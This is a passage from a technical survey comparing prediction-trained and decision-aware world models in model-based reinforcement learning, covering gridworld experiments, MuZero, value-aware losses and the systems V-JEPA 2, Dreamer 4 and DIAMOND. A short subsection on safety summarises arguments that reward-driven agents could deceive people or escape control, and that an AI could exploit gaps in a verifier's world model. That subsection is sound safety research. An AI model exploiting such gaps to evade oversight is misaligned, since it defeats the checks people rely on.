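Of the 55 models Wang and colleagues studied, 48 are the true dynamics plus random noise. One noise level applies to the six relevant numbers and another to the six irrelevant ones, and the 48 models cover every combination of eight relevant levels and six irrelevant levels. The noise enters at every predicted step, so it compounds over a rollout. The other seven models are trained neural networks.

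They measured total error as the squared error averaged over all 12 numbers and ten rollout steps. Their alternative, decision-relevant prediction error, counts only the relevant numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

Here $H = 10$, $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of number $j$ at step $t$, and $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the predicted value. The weight $w_j$ reflects how much the optimal value function changes when only number $j$ changes. The agent's horizontal position has the largest weight, 0.29, and the irrelevant numbers have weight zero.

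The same planner tested each of the 48 noise models for 300 episodes. It uses the model to predict the state that each of the 256 possible four-action sequences leads to, then looks up the exact optimal value of that predicted state. Like PETS, it replans after every action.

| Models | Rank correlation of success with total error | Rank correlation of success with decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|
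| All 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| The 48 noise models | −0.32 | −0.98 |

A rank correlation of −1 would mean that success never rises as error increases. The sharpest contrast is between two models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The first has noise only on irrelevant numbers and succeeds in 97% of episodes, while the second has most of its noise on relevant numbers and succeeds in 37%. Another model has about 12 times the total error of the second but still succeeds in 97% of episodes, because all its noise is on irrelevant numbers. Across 77 pairs of models whose total errors differ by at most 10%, the difference in relevant error has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the difference in success.

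Small errors do not lower the success rate, even when they are relevant. Success stays at 97% with relevant noise of up to 0.1 of a cell per step, then falls to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest cell, which removes small errors before they affect a decision. Deeper search makes relevant noise more harmful because the noise accumulates over more steps before the planner evaluates the result. Irrelevant noise makes no difference at any search depth tested.

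Wang and colleagues also tried noise that persists from one step to the next, which is closer to the errors trained networks make. Irrelevant noise remained harmless. With relevant noise of 0.25 of a cell, success was 67% when the noise was independent, 48% when the correlation between successive steps was 0.5, and 74% when it was 0.9. They attribute part of the recovery to replanning from the true state, which offsets persistent errors. The effect of a relevant error on success therefore depends on its pattern over time as well as its size.

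### A change of task

Which variables are relevant depends on the task and can change while the environment stays the same. Wang and colleagues showed this with a second task in which the colour matters. It determines which of two possible goals is active, and entering the other goal ends the episode with a reward of −1.

One experiment compared a model with noise on the colour to a model with equally strong noise on the flipping bit. The colour-noise model was slightly more accurate overall, with a total error of 0.310 against 0.333. Both models succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the second task, the flipping-bit model stayed at 97%, but the colour-noise model dropped to 82%, with 35 of its 240 episodes ending at the wrong goal and 8 running out of time.

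The two models tied in the first task, but in the second, the model with the lower total error did clearly worse. The paper calls this a reversal of the models' ranking, although neither model ranked higher in the first task. Neither model changed between the tasks, so no error measure that ignores the task could have predicted the difference. Decision-relevant error, recalculated for the second task, does identify the failing model. It is 0.214 for the model with colour noise and 0.000 for the model with noise on the flipping bit.

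### What the trained networks add

Decision-relevant error predicts success much less well for the seven trained networks. Both it and total error have a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so higher error goes with slightly more success among these networks. This figure is very uncertain with only seven networks, but the evidence for the new measure still comes from the noise models.

One of these networks, trained only on the relevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven (0.011) but succeeded in only 4% of episodes. A network trained equally on all 12 numbers had an error of 0.076 and succeeded in 75%. Wang and colleagues attribute the first network's failures to its rollouts drifting away from its training data. A network takes all 12 numbers as input at each step, so bad predictions of irrelevant numbers can worsen its later predictions of relevant ones. This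 can't happen in the noise models, because the true dynamics ignore the irrelevant numbers.

A separate network learned from 12,000 random transitions, few of which include picking up the key. Its average errors are small for every number in the state, and its total error is similar to that of noise models that succeed 97% of the time. But at the moment of pickup, when the carrying flag should become 1, the network predicts 0.19. In its rollouts, a door opens only if the flag is above 0.5, so every route to the goal is blocked. The agent moves back and forth on the western side and never succeeds. Decision-relevant error is also an average, so it too can hide a large error on a rare event.

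Giving extra weight to pickups and door openings in the training loss produced the highest success rate, 79%, compared with 75% for equal weighting. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the two figures. Raising the weight of the relevant numbers throughout training lowered success to 35%.

### How far the gridworld results reach

Wang and colleagues know which variables are relevant because they designed the environment. The planner's value lookup also uses only the relevant numbers, so irrelevant errors in the noise models cannot affect its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition, and present the size of the effect as the empirical finding. A planner that used a value function learned from images might also respond to irrelevant features, and errors in those features would then affect its choices.

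The weak correlation between total error and success also depends on which models the study included. Their irrelevant noise varied widely, which makes total error a poor guide to success. Among the eight models with no added irrelevant noise, total error rises steadily from 0.020 to 0.138 while success falls from 97% to 37%, so total error ranks these models almost perfectly. The study shows that total error can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens with models trained in practice, because the designers chose the balance of relevant and irrelevant noise.

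The measure is difficult to use without a known list of relevant variables. In the original task, adding just the colour to this list weakened the correlation for the noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables made no difference, but only because the noise affected all six at the same scale.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from exploratory data by learning a value function and checking how much it responded to each variable. The estimates put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and among the relevant ones their correlation with the true weights was only 0.09. The resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. On the noise models, error in the value of the predicted state gives the same correlation of −0.98 as decision-relevant error, and measuring it doesn't require a list of variables. It requires the optimal value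 function, which an agent doesn't have when it starts to learn. Value-aware losses, which train the model on errors in value, have to use an estimate instead.

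## The case for training the model on prediction alone

A value-aware loss needs a value function, which is specific to one task. Supporters of pure prediction prefer to train the model without one, so that it can be reused for other tasks and can learn from data without reward labels.

### One model for many goals

A model that matches the real dynamics exactly gives the right return for every policy and every reward function, which is the zero-error case of the simulation lemma. Any other model gives the wrong return for some reward function. If it has the wrong probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for example, it predicts the wrong return when the reward is 1 for being in $s'$ at the next step and 0 otherwise. The exact dynamics also maximise expected log-likelihood, so prediction is the natural training target when designers can't say in advance what an agent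 will have to do.

Real agents face some range of tasks, not every conceivable one. Zhu writes the aim of a generalist agent as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\Big[\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the environment and $g$ the task. The task appears in the reward but not in the dynamics, so whatever the agent learns about $p$ stays true when $g$ changes. In Wang and colleagues' gridworld, a loss built from the first task's values would put no weight on the colour, and the designer would have to retrain the model once the colour mattered. A model trained to predict all 12 numbers covers the colour from the start. Reuse still depends on the data, which is why Lambert and colleagues' cartpole models did worse when the goal moved.

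### Learning without rewards

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, observes that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours. A self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly, whereas a person can predict the skid from everyday knowledge of physics. LeCun hypothesizes that people and animals pick up this background knowledge mostly by watching, "in a task-independent, unsupervised way". Some of it may also come from evolution, which selects for survival, and survival is closer to a reward than to a prediction loss.

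Machines have plenty to watch, since video is far more abundant than recordings of robots with their actions and rewards. But video rarely comes with a record of the actions behind it. A model trained on it learns

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid o_{\le t})\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a),$$

an average over whatever the people on film chose to do. If the drivers in the videos nearly always brake at red lights, the model will predict that the car stops, and its training will have taught it little about what happens when the driver accelerates. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, accordingly give little weight to futures that look plausible but don't follow from the robot's actions.

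A model trained on video without recorded actions is usually trained further on a smaller set of recordings that include them. Another option is to use an inverse dynamics model to infer the action from two successive observations. Zhu warns that the agent may be unable to bring about some predicted transitions, and that several actions may produce much the same outcome. Training on video therefore reduces the need for action data but doesn't remove it.

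Prediction also provides more feedback per example. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, while predicting future video frames provides millions. A reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit. The difference matters most when rewards are rare. An agent that has never reached its goal has received only zeros, which don't indicate which states are closer to success, but the model can still learn from each of the agent's transitions.

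Counting bits overstates the advantage, because most of the bits in a video describe backgrounds that hardly change or don't matter. Dense feedback also doesn't help with events that are rare in the data, such as the key pickup that the gridworld network failed to predict.

### What an optimal learner has to remember

Bayesian reinforcement learning provides the most formal argument for prediction. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set of dynamics, and updates it after each transition. Under dynamics $M$, the probability of the observed states, given the actions, is a product of one-step terms:

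$$\prod_t M(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The order of the factors makes no difference, so with a finite number of states, the agent can reduce its whole history to counts of how often each action in each state led to each next state. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, point out that this works because the agent sees the full state. With camera images, single transitions between frames would not be enough.

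The counts and the current state together make up the hyperstate. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the hyperstate is a sufficient statistic, which means that nothing else in the history could improve the agent's decisions. Let $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ be the count for one transition, including a starting count from the prior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, gives the optimal value for a known reward function as

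$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\, V^*(s',\phi') \Big],$$

where $\phi'$ is $\phi$ with one added to the count for the transition that has just occurred. The fraction is the predicted probability of $s'$. Reward plays no part in updating the counts and enters only when the agent plans. Even a perfect learner, then, has no need to fit its beliefs about the dynamics to the task.

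Because $\phi'$ appears on the right-hand side, the planner also takes into account what each action would teach it. Suppose an agent has two choices left. A safe action pays 0.55, and a risky one pays 1 with an unknown probability. If the counts are one success and one failure, the estimated probability is 0.5. Trying the risky action first is worth

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108,$$

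since a success raises the estimate to 2/3 and makes a second try worthwhile, while a failure sends the agent back to the safe action. Playing safe twice is worth only 1.10. With 100 successes and 100 failures the estimate is again 0.5, but one more success would barely change it, so the agent should play safe both times.

Ordinary likelihood training produces a single best-fitting model, which would give 0.5 in both cases and so could not distinguish them. The Bayesian argument therefore supports learning from one-step transitions, but only for an agent that also tracks its uncertainty.

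Doing this exactly is intractable for all but very small problems. According to the survey, if every state can lead to every other, the number of reachable hyperstates after $t$ steps is $|\mathcal{S}|^t$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. With five states and ten steps, that is about 9.8 million. In this simple setting the agent can store its beliefs easily, but planning with them is hard. With a neural network, storage is hard too, because the belief is a distribution over all the network's weights, which no short list of counts can summarise.

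*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes an approximate planner that draws one possible set of dynamics for each simulated episode and keeps it throughout, so it doesn't have to update its beliefs at every simulated step. Its choices converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. The five networks in PETS are a much cruder substitute for a full distribution over possible dynamics.

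The argument also requires that the model be able to represent the real dynamics. A table of counts can do this for any finite set of states, but a network of limited size may not be able to. The theorem therefore does not apply to Joseph and colleagues' windy cartpole.

### A world model with a separate cost

LeCun's 2022 paper applies the preference for prediction to the design of a whole agent. A perception module estimates the current state, an actor proposes actions, and the world model predicts their results. A cost module scores the predicted states, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others for the current task.

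The cost of a state has a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The intrinsic costs $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are built-in drives that learning can't change, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged. The critics $\mathrm{TC}_j$ learn from memory to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. The actor uses model-predictive control to minimize the total cost over the predicted states. A new goal then requires new weights or a new critic, while the world model keeps what it has learned.

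The model uses a form of next-latent prediction that LeCun calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It can include an extra variable to represent uncertainty. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) says this variable should carry as little information as possible. The encoder can drop details that are hard to predict. Meta AI gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on roadside trees.

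Leaves are an easy example because they are both unpredictable and irrelevant. The bounce of a ball on rough ground is also hard to predict, but it may decide a point in tennis. Zhu calls a latent code control-sufficient if an agent using it can do as well as one using the full history, and notes that accurate latent prediction doesn't guarantee this.

In LeCun's design, the configurator prepares the world model to simulate only the aspects of the world that are relevant to the current task. Task information therefore enters the model through a module that he calls "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. The separation between the model and the task is also loose because gradients of the cost can pass through the world model for learning as well as planning, and a built-in drive such as curiosity affects which data the model is trained on.

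### Where reward enters in recent systems

Three systems from 2024 and 2025 show different ways of combining a prediction-trained model with a task.

| System | What the world model learns from | Where a goal or reward enters |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video, then robot recordings with actions | Goal images, when the robot plans |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded Minecraft play | A reward predictor and a policy, added after the first stage of training |
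| DIAMOND | The agent's own Atari play | A separate reward predictor, and a policy that also gathers the data |

*V-JEPA 2* is the closest to LeCun's plan. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels, then froze it and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A cross-entropy planner chose the robot's actions to reach goal images. The system picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of trials on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. Training used no reward, but people supplied intermediate goal images for these tasks, which made planning easier.

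*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learns only to predict video in its first stage of training. In the second stage, the researchers add a policy and a reward predictor and train them together with the world model. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning on imagined episodes. Dreamer 4 was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes. The world model needed action labels for only a small part of the roughly 2,500 hours of recorded play. However, the recordings show people pursuing goals in the game, so the data reflect useful behaviour even where the loss contains no reward.

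The third system, DIAMOND, provides evidence that more detailed prediction can improve control. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) suspected that compressing each frame into a few discrete codes makes world models lose small details that matter. In one such model, IRIS, an object could change from an enemy into a reward and back between frames. DIAMOND instead generates frames with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image in several steps.

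The loss used to train DIAMOND's diffusion model contained no reward. The researchers tested DIAMOND on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 actions of real experience in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, DIAMOND averaged 1.46, compared with 1.05 for IRIS. This was the best result at the time for an agent trained entirely inside a world model.

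A few games account for much of DIAMOND's lead. When the average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, DIAMOND and STORM, an earlier system with discrete codes, both score about 0.64. DIAMOND also differs from IRIS in its whole architecture, not only in visual detail. The result still counts against the view that pixel accuracy is wasted effort, because a few pixels can determine whether the agent should approach an object or avoid it.

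### Prediction as a safety measure

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that highly capable agents trained to pursue rewards could deceive people or escape their control. They therefore propose a "Scientist AI" without goals, which explains observations and answers questions but doesn't act. One component generates theories of the world, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

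This use needs well-calibrated probabilities for rare harms, which average likelihood tests only weakly. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 1 in 1,000 and the model estimates 1 in 10,000. The error lowers the model's average log-likelihood by only about 0.0014, but a guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated probability of harm above 1 in 2,000 would let this one through. Bengio and colleagues want the system to weigh many theories instead of trusting one, which should reduce overconfidence. However, weighing many theories also brings back the difficulty of maintaining a full Bayesian distribution.

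*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires more than calibrated estimates. It combines a world model with a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which must prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. If the model leaves out a way in which a plan can cause harm, the plan may pass the check, and an AI that searches hard for plans that pass is likely to find such gaps. This is model exploitation with a verifier in place of a reward function. The model therefore needs error bounds that hold for every plan the system might propose, and good average accuracy on past data does not provide them. The model can be imprecise if it errs on the side of caution, for example by overestimating the chance of harm.

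Objective mismatch is not a theme of either paper, although both discuss what happens when a world model is wrong. Their argument for leaving reward out of the model is separate from the question of performance, so a designer who accepted their argument might keep a model trained only on prediction even if a reward-trained one led to more reward.

### What a finite model leaves out

Every trained model has limited capacity and has to leave something out, and a prediction loss determines what it leaves out without regard to the task. A linear code of $k$ numbers, trained to rebuild images with the least squared error, keeps the $k$ directions in which the images vary most and discards the others. If moving clouds behind a cartpole change more pixels than the pole does, a small code will keep the clouds and lose the pole.

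One reply is that scale solves this, because a larger code eventually has room for both. Lee and colleagues' example of the payoff and the ten irrelevant signals partly supports this reply, since the failure disappears once the model has a separate number for the payoff. LeCun, who is also on this side, does not rely on scale. He writes that he does not believe "scaling is enough" for models that generate their predictions token by token, and he expects abstraction to remove what doesn't matter.

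The reply succeeds only if error on the details that affect decisions falls as models grow. A fall in total error doesn't establish this, because the remaining error may be concentrated in predictions of the pole. The decision-relevant error also has to become small compared with the differences in value between actions, and it has to be small for the plans the planner actually picks, which may lie outside the training data. Extra parameters can't replace missing transitions, and a larger dataset helps only if it contains them.

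Decision-aware models can also be scaled up, so a fair test would give both kinds of model the same data and computing power. It should also consider how many tasks each model can serve. A model trained only on prediction that needs five times the capacity to match a specialised one is a poor choice for a single task, but it may need less capacity overall if it can replace twenty specialised models.

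## The case for training the model for its decisions

A finite model has to leave something out, and supporters of decision-aware training want that choice to depend on how the agent uses the model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it to represent what its planning depends on. In the cartpole scene with moving clouds, for example, a code too small to represent everything should keep the pole and leave out the clouds.

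Wei and colleagues sort the 46 papers in their survey into four groups:

- Distribution correction allows for the difference between the training data and the states that the current policy visits, mostly by giving some transitions more weight.
- Control as inference treats good behaviour as something to infer by probability theory, and derives the training objectives of both model and policy from that one problem.
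- Value equivalence trains the model to produce the same value estimates as the real environment.
- Differentiable planning builds the planner into the network, so that the task's own objective can adjust the model.

Recent papers have concentrated on distribution correction, which usually keeps the likelihood loss, and on control as inference.

### A loss from the Bellman update

Farahmand and colleagues derived their value-aware loss from the way a planner uses the model. A planner based on value iteration starts with a rough value function $V$ and uses the Bellman equations as an update rule, computing $Q$ from the current $V$ and then a better $V$ from $Q$, over and over. The dynamics enter this Bellman update only through the average of $V$ over next states. If the agent uses $\hat M$ in place of $M$, the updated $Q(s,a)$ is therefore wrong by exactly $\gamma$ times the difference between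 two averages. Squaring that difference and averaging over the data $\mathcal{D}$ gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\hat M) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat M}[V(s')]\,\Big|^2.$$

*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based* (2021) points out that predicting the wrong next state does no harm if it has the same value as the true one. Likelihood training, however, penalises any departure from the observed state. In cartpole, a state and its mirror image have the same value. A model that always predicted the mirror image of the true next state would therefore have a value-aware loss of zero despite a very low likelihood, and an agent using it to look one step ahead would still push the cart the right way.

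The value-aware loss also fixes the failure in Lee and colleagues' example, where likelihood training blended each option's payoff with ten irrelevant signals and the agent picked the worse option. Because only the payoff affects the value, training with this loss sets the predicted payoff probabilities to the true ones, 0.8 and 0.3, and the agent picks the better option.

The value-aware loss does not correct the choice between a safe and a risky action. Model A undervalues the risky action by 0.3, so the agent wrongly chooses the safe one, while Model B overvalues it by 0.7, so the agent rightly chooses the risky one. The squared value error is 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B, so the loss wrongly ranks A above B, as likelihood does. This happens because the loss does not account for the alternative action. However, the value error is in units of reward, so a designer can compare it directly with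 the gap in value between the actions, as Lee and colleagues' guarantee requires.

### When the value function is unknown

The loss requires $V$, which the agent is using the model to find. The 2017 version dealt with this by assuming the worst. It replaced $V$ with whichever function, in the class $\mathcal{F}$ that the planner can represent, makes the model look worst at each state and action:

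$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\sup_{V\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat M}[V(s')]\,\Big|^2.$$

A model that does well on this loss is safe to use with any function in the class. The loss is still less demanding than likelihood. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, shows that if no function in $\mathcal{F}$ exceeds $V_{\max}$ in size, the worst-case difference at any state and action is at most

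$$V_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,\hat M)}.$$

A very good likelihood therefore ensures a good Bellman update, but a model with a poor likelihood can also give a good update. Farahmand mentions the extreme case in which every function in $\mathcal{F}$ is constant, so the value-aware loss is zero however wrong the model is.

When the class of value functions is wide, the value-aware loss depends little on the task. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) shows this for the class of all functions whose slope stays below a fixed limit. Minimising the worst-case loss over that class is the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the model's distribution into the true one. This is a prediction loss, and the task can affect it only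 through the designer's choice of how to measure distance between states. For narrower classes, the Wasserstein distance is only an upper bound on the value-aware loss, according to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Minimising over models while maximising over value functions is also hard unless $\mathcal{F}$ has a simple form, such as weighted sums of fixed features. Farahmand's iterative version avoids the problem. Value iteration never needs the model to be right about every function at once. In round $k$ it averages only the current estimate $\hat V_k$, so the agent can fit the model to that function alone:

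$$\hat M_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\hat M}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big|\,\hat V_k(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[\hat V_k(s')]\,\Big|^2.$$

The agent then performs one Bellman update with this model, collects more data and fits the model again to the new estimate.

Farahmand proves that the squared value error in each round is at most the smallest error any available model could achieve on $\hat V_k$, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. That smallest error depends on how well the available models can match values rather than the dynamics, so a model too small to describe the environment can still be good enough. The proof assumes that each round uses fresh data and that the value function does not depend on those data. Agents that reuse their experience satisfy neither condition.

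### How many models are good enough

An agent that keeps improving needs its model to work for many policies and value functions. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, the Bellman update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim M}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Grimm and colleagues start with the set $\Pi$ of policies and the set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the agent will use. They call a model value equivalent to the environment for these sets if its update $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$ equals the true update $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. Each policy or function added to the sets adds a condition that the model must meet, so fewer models qualify.

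They also work out how quickly the choice narrows. With $m$ independent policies, $k$ independent functions, known rewards and finite numbers of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, the qualifying models form a set of dimension at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big).$$

A transition model of an environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 probability distributions with 99 free numbers each, or 39,600 free numbers in all. Every possible policy in that environment is a state-by-state mixture of just four policies, each of which always takes a different one of the four actions.

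| Independent value functions to match | Free numbers left, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39,600 |
| 10 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0 |

With 100 functions, only the true dynamics remain. Training a model purely on prediction therefore aims for the last row of the table, and the two camps disagree partly about which row an agent needs. An agent that might receive any reward function needs the last row, but one whose value estimates are always weighted sums of ten fixed features needs only the second, because a model that matches the features also matches every weighted sum of them. Grimm and colleagues show that such a model is as good for that agent as the exact dynamics, so the designer can pick the simplest one that qualifies.

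Likelihood training can miss these models even when they are available, as it does in Lee and colleagues' example.

Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on cartpole and two small grid tasks, Catch and Four Rooms, using data from random actions and restricting the models' capacity by varying amounts. On the grid tasks, value-equivalent models led to better policies at every capacity, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most restricted. Some of these tests used the true value functions of random policies as $\mathcal{V}$, which a learning agent would not have. The cartpole tests are more convincing in this respect because $\mathcal{V}$ consisted of randomly generated neural networks, which need no knowledge of the task, and the value-equivalent models still performed much better.

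### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known agent of this type. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train three networks together on stretches of recorded play:

1. A representation network turns the observations up to time $t$ into a hidden state.
2. A dynamics network takes the hidden state and the action that the agent really took next, and outputs a predicted reward and a new hidden state. It repeats this for five steps without seeing any later observation.
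3. At each step, a prediction network reads off a policy and a value from the hidden state.
4. The loss compares these outputs with three targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari the next few rewards plus a discounted estimate of what follows. The policy target is the set of action probabilities that the agent's search produced at that point in the game.
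5. Gradients of the summed loss flow back through all five steps and adjust the three networks at once.

Writing $u$, $z$ and $\pi$ for the reward, value and policy targets and $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ for the outputs after $k$ imagined steps, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where the last term discourages large weights. Nothing in it compares a hidden state with a later frame, or with the code of a later frame. The hidden state only has to support the three outputs.

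Monte Carlo tree search supplies the policy target. It grows a tree of imagined action sequences and explores the promising branches further. It usually finds better moves than the policy network proposes, so the network learns to imitate it, and the next search starts from a better policy.

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with the best model-free agents on 57 Atari games. In the table, 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero Reanalyze is a version that searches old games again to refresh the targets.

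| Agent | Game frames | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |

In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaZero, which plans with the actual rules. MuZero's learned model also matched a perfect model even with ten seconds of search, though it was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

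These results show that an agent can plan at a superhuman level without being trained to predict observations. They are weaker evidence that the loss is the reason, because MuZero also differs from its rivals in its search and architecture. In Atari, search contributed little once training was over, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves from the policy network alone. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the training objective with a model-free one on Ms. Pacman and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and finished much lower. This result supports learning from search, but the experiment didn't compare a value loss with a prediction loss.

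### A bias towards certainty

The value-aware loss compares two averages, whereas MuZero's loss compares one imagined outcome with one real one. If the model is random, so that it draws its next state from a distribution, this makes a difference. For a fixed value function,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s') - V(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{M}[V]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\hat M}(V) + \mathrm{Var}_{M}(V).$$

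The environment fixes the last term, but the model can lower the middle one by becoming more certain than it should be. In the two-action example, let $p$ be the model's probability that the risky action pays, and treat the payoff of 2 or 0 as the value of the next state. The expected loss is then

$$4\big[(p-0.6)^2 + p(1-p) + 0.24\big] = 2.4 - 0.8p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 1$. Unlimited data would lead to a model in which the risky action always pays. The agent would gamble, which happens to be right when the safe action gives 1 but would be wrong if it gave 1.5.

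Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the sampled losses in this family are uncalibrated, meaning that their minimum can lie at a wrong model even when the right one is available. They correct this by drawing at least two next states from the model, estimating the variance of those states' values and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, this removes the term $p(1-p)$ and returns the minimum to 0.6.

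MuZero's loss also biases the value function, which it trains along with the model. Suppose a position leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. If the model samples a win when the real game ended in a loss, the update pulls the value of the winning state down towards the value of the losing state. After many such updates, both states have a value of about one half, so the agent can't tell them apart. *λ-models* (2023) had pointed out that MuZero's loss gives wrong values in random environments even when the model is correct. Subtracting the variance doesn't remove this bias, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary value-learning method for the value function.

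Both biases arise from randomness in the model. A random environment causes them only indirectly, because an accurate model of it is also random. MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so it avoids both. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be enough even in a random environment, at least one step ahead and under certain continuity conditions, because it can predict an in-between state whose value equals the average value of the possible next states. Their proof does not guarantee that training will find such a model.

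They tested the correction on seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks, which are among the hardest in a standard benchmark. It clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid, which shows that the bias is real, but it made less difference on the dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, although the simulator has no randomness, possibly because they make it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors. On the humanoid, the best results came from a deterministic model with the iterative value-aware loss, which needs no correction, so designers can often avoid the bias.

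### One objective for the model and the policy

A more ambitious approach trains the model and the policy on the same quantity, so that an improvement in either counts as progress on the task. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive such an objective for tasks with positive rewards. It is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true return:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big((1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log\frac{M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)\Big)\Big].$$

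The right-hand side is the policy's reward in the model, minus a penalty for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. A policy can't raise it by exploiting the model's errors, because the penalty cancels the gain. $M$ is unknown, so the agent estimates the ratio of the two transition probabilities with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

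In a random environment, the model that maximises this bound is not the true one. It multiplies the probability of each trajectory by its return, which makes it optimistic. Suppose a one-step task gives 3 or 1 with equal probability. The best model puts the probability of 3 at

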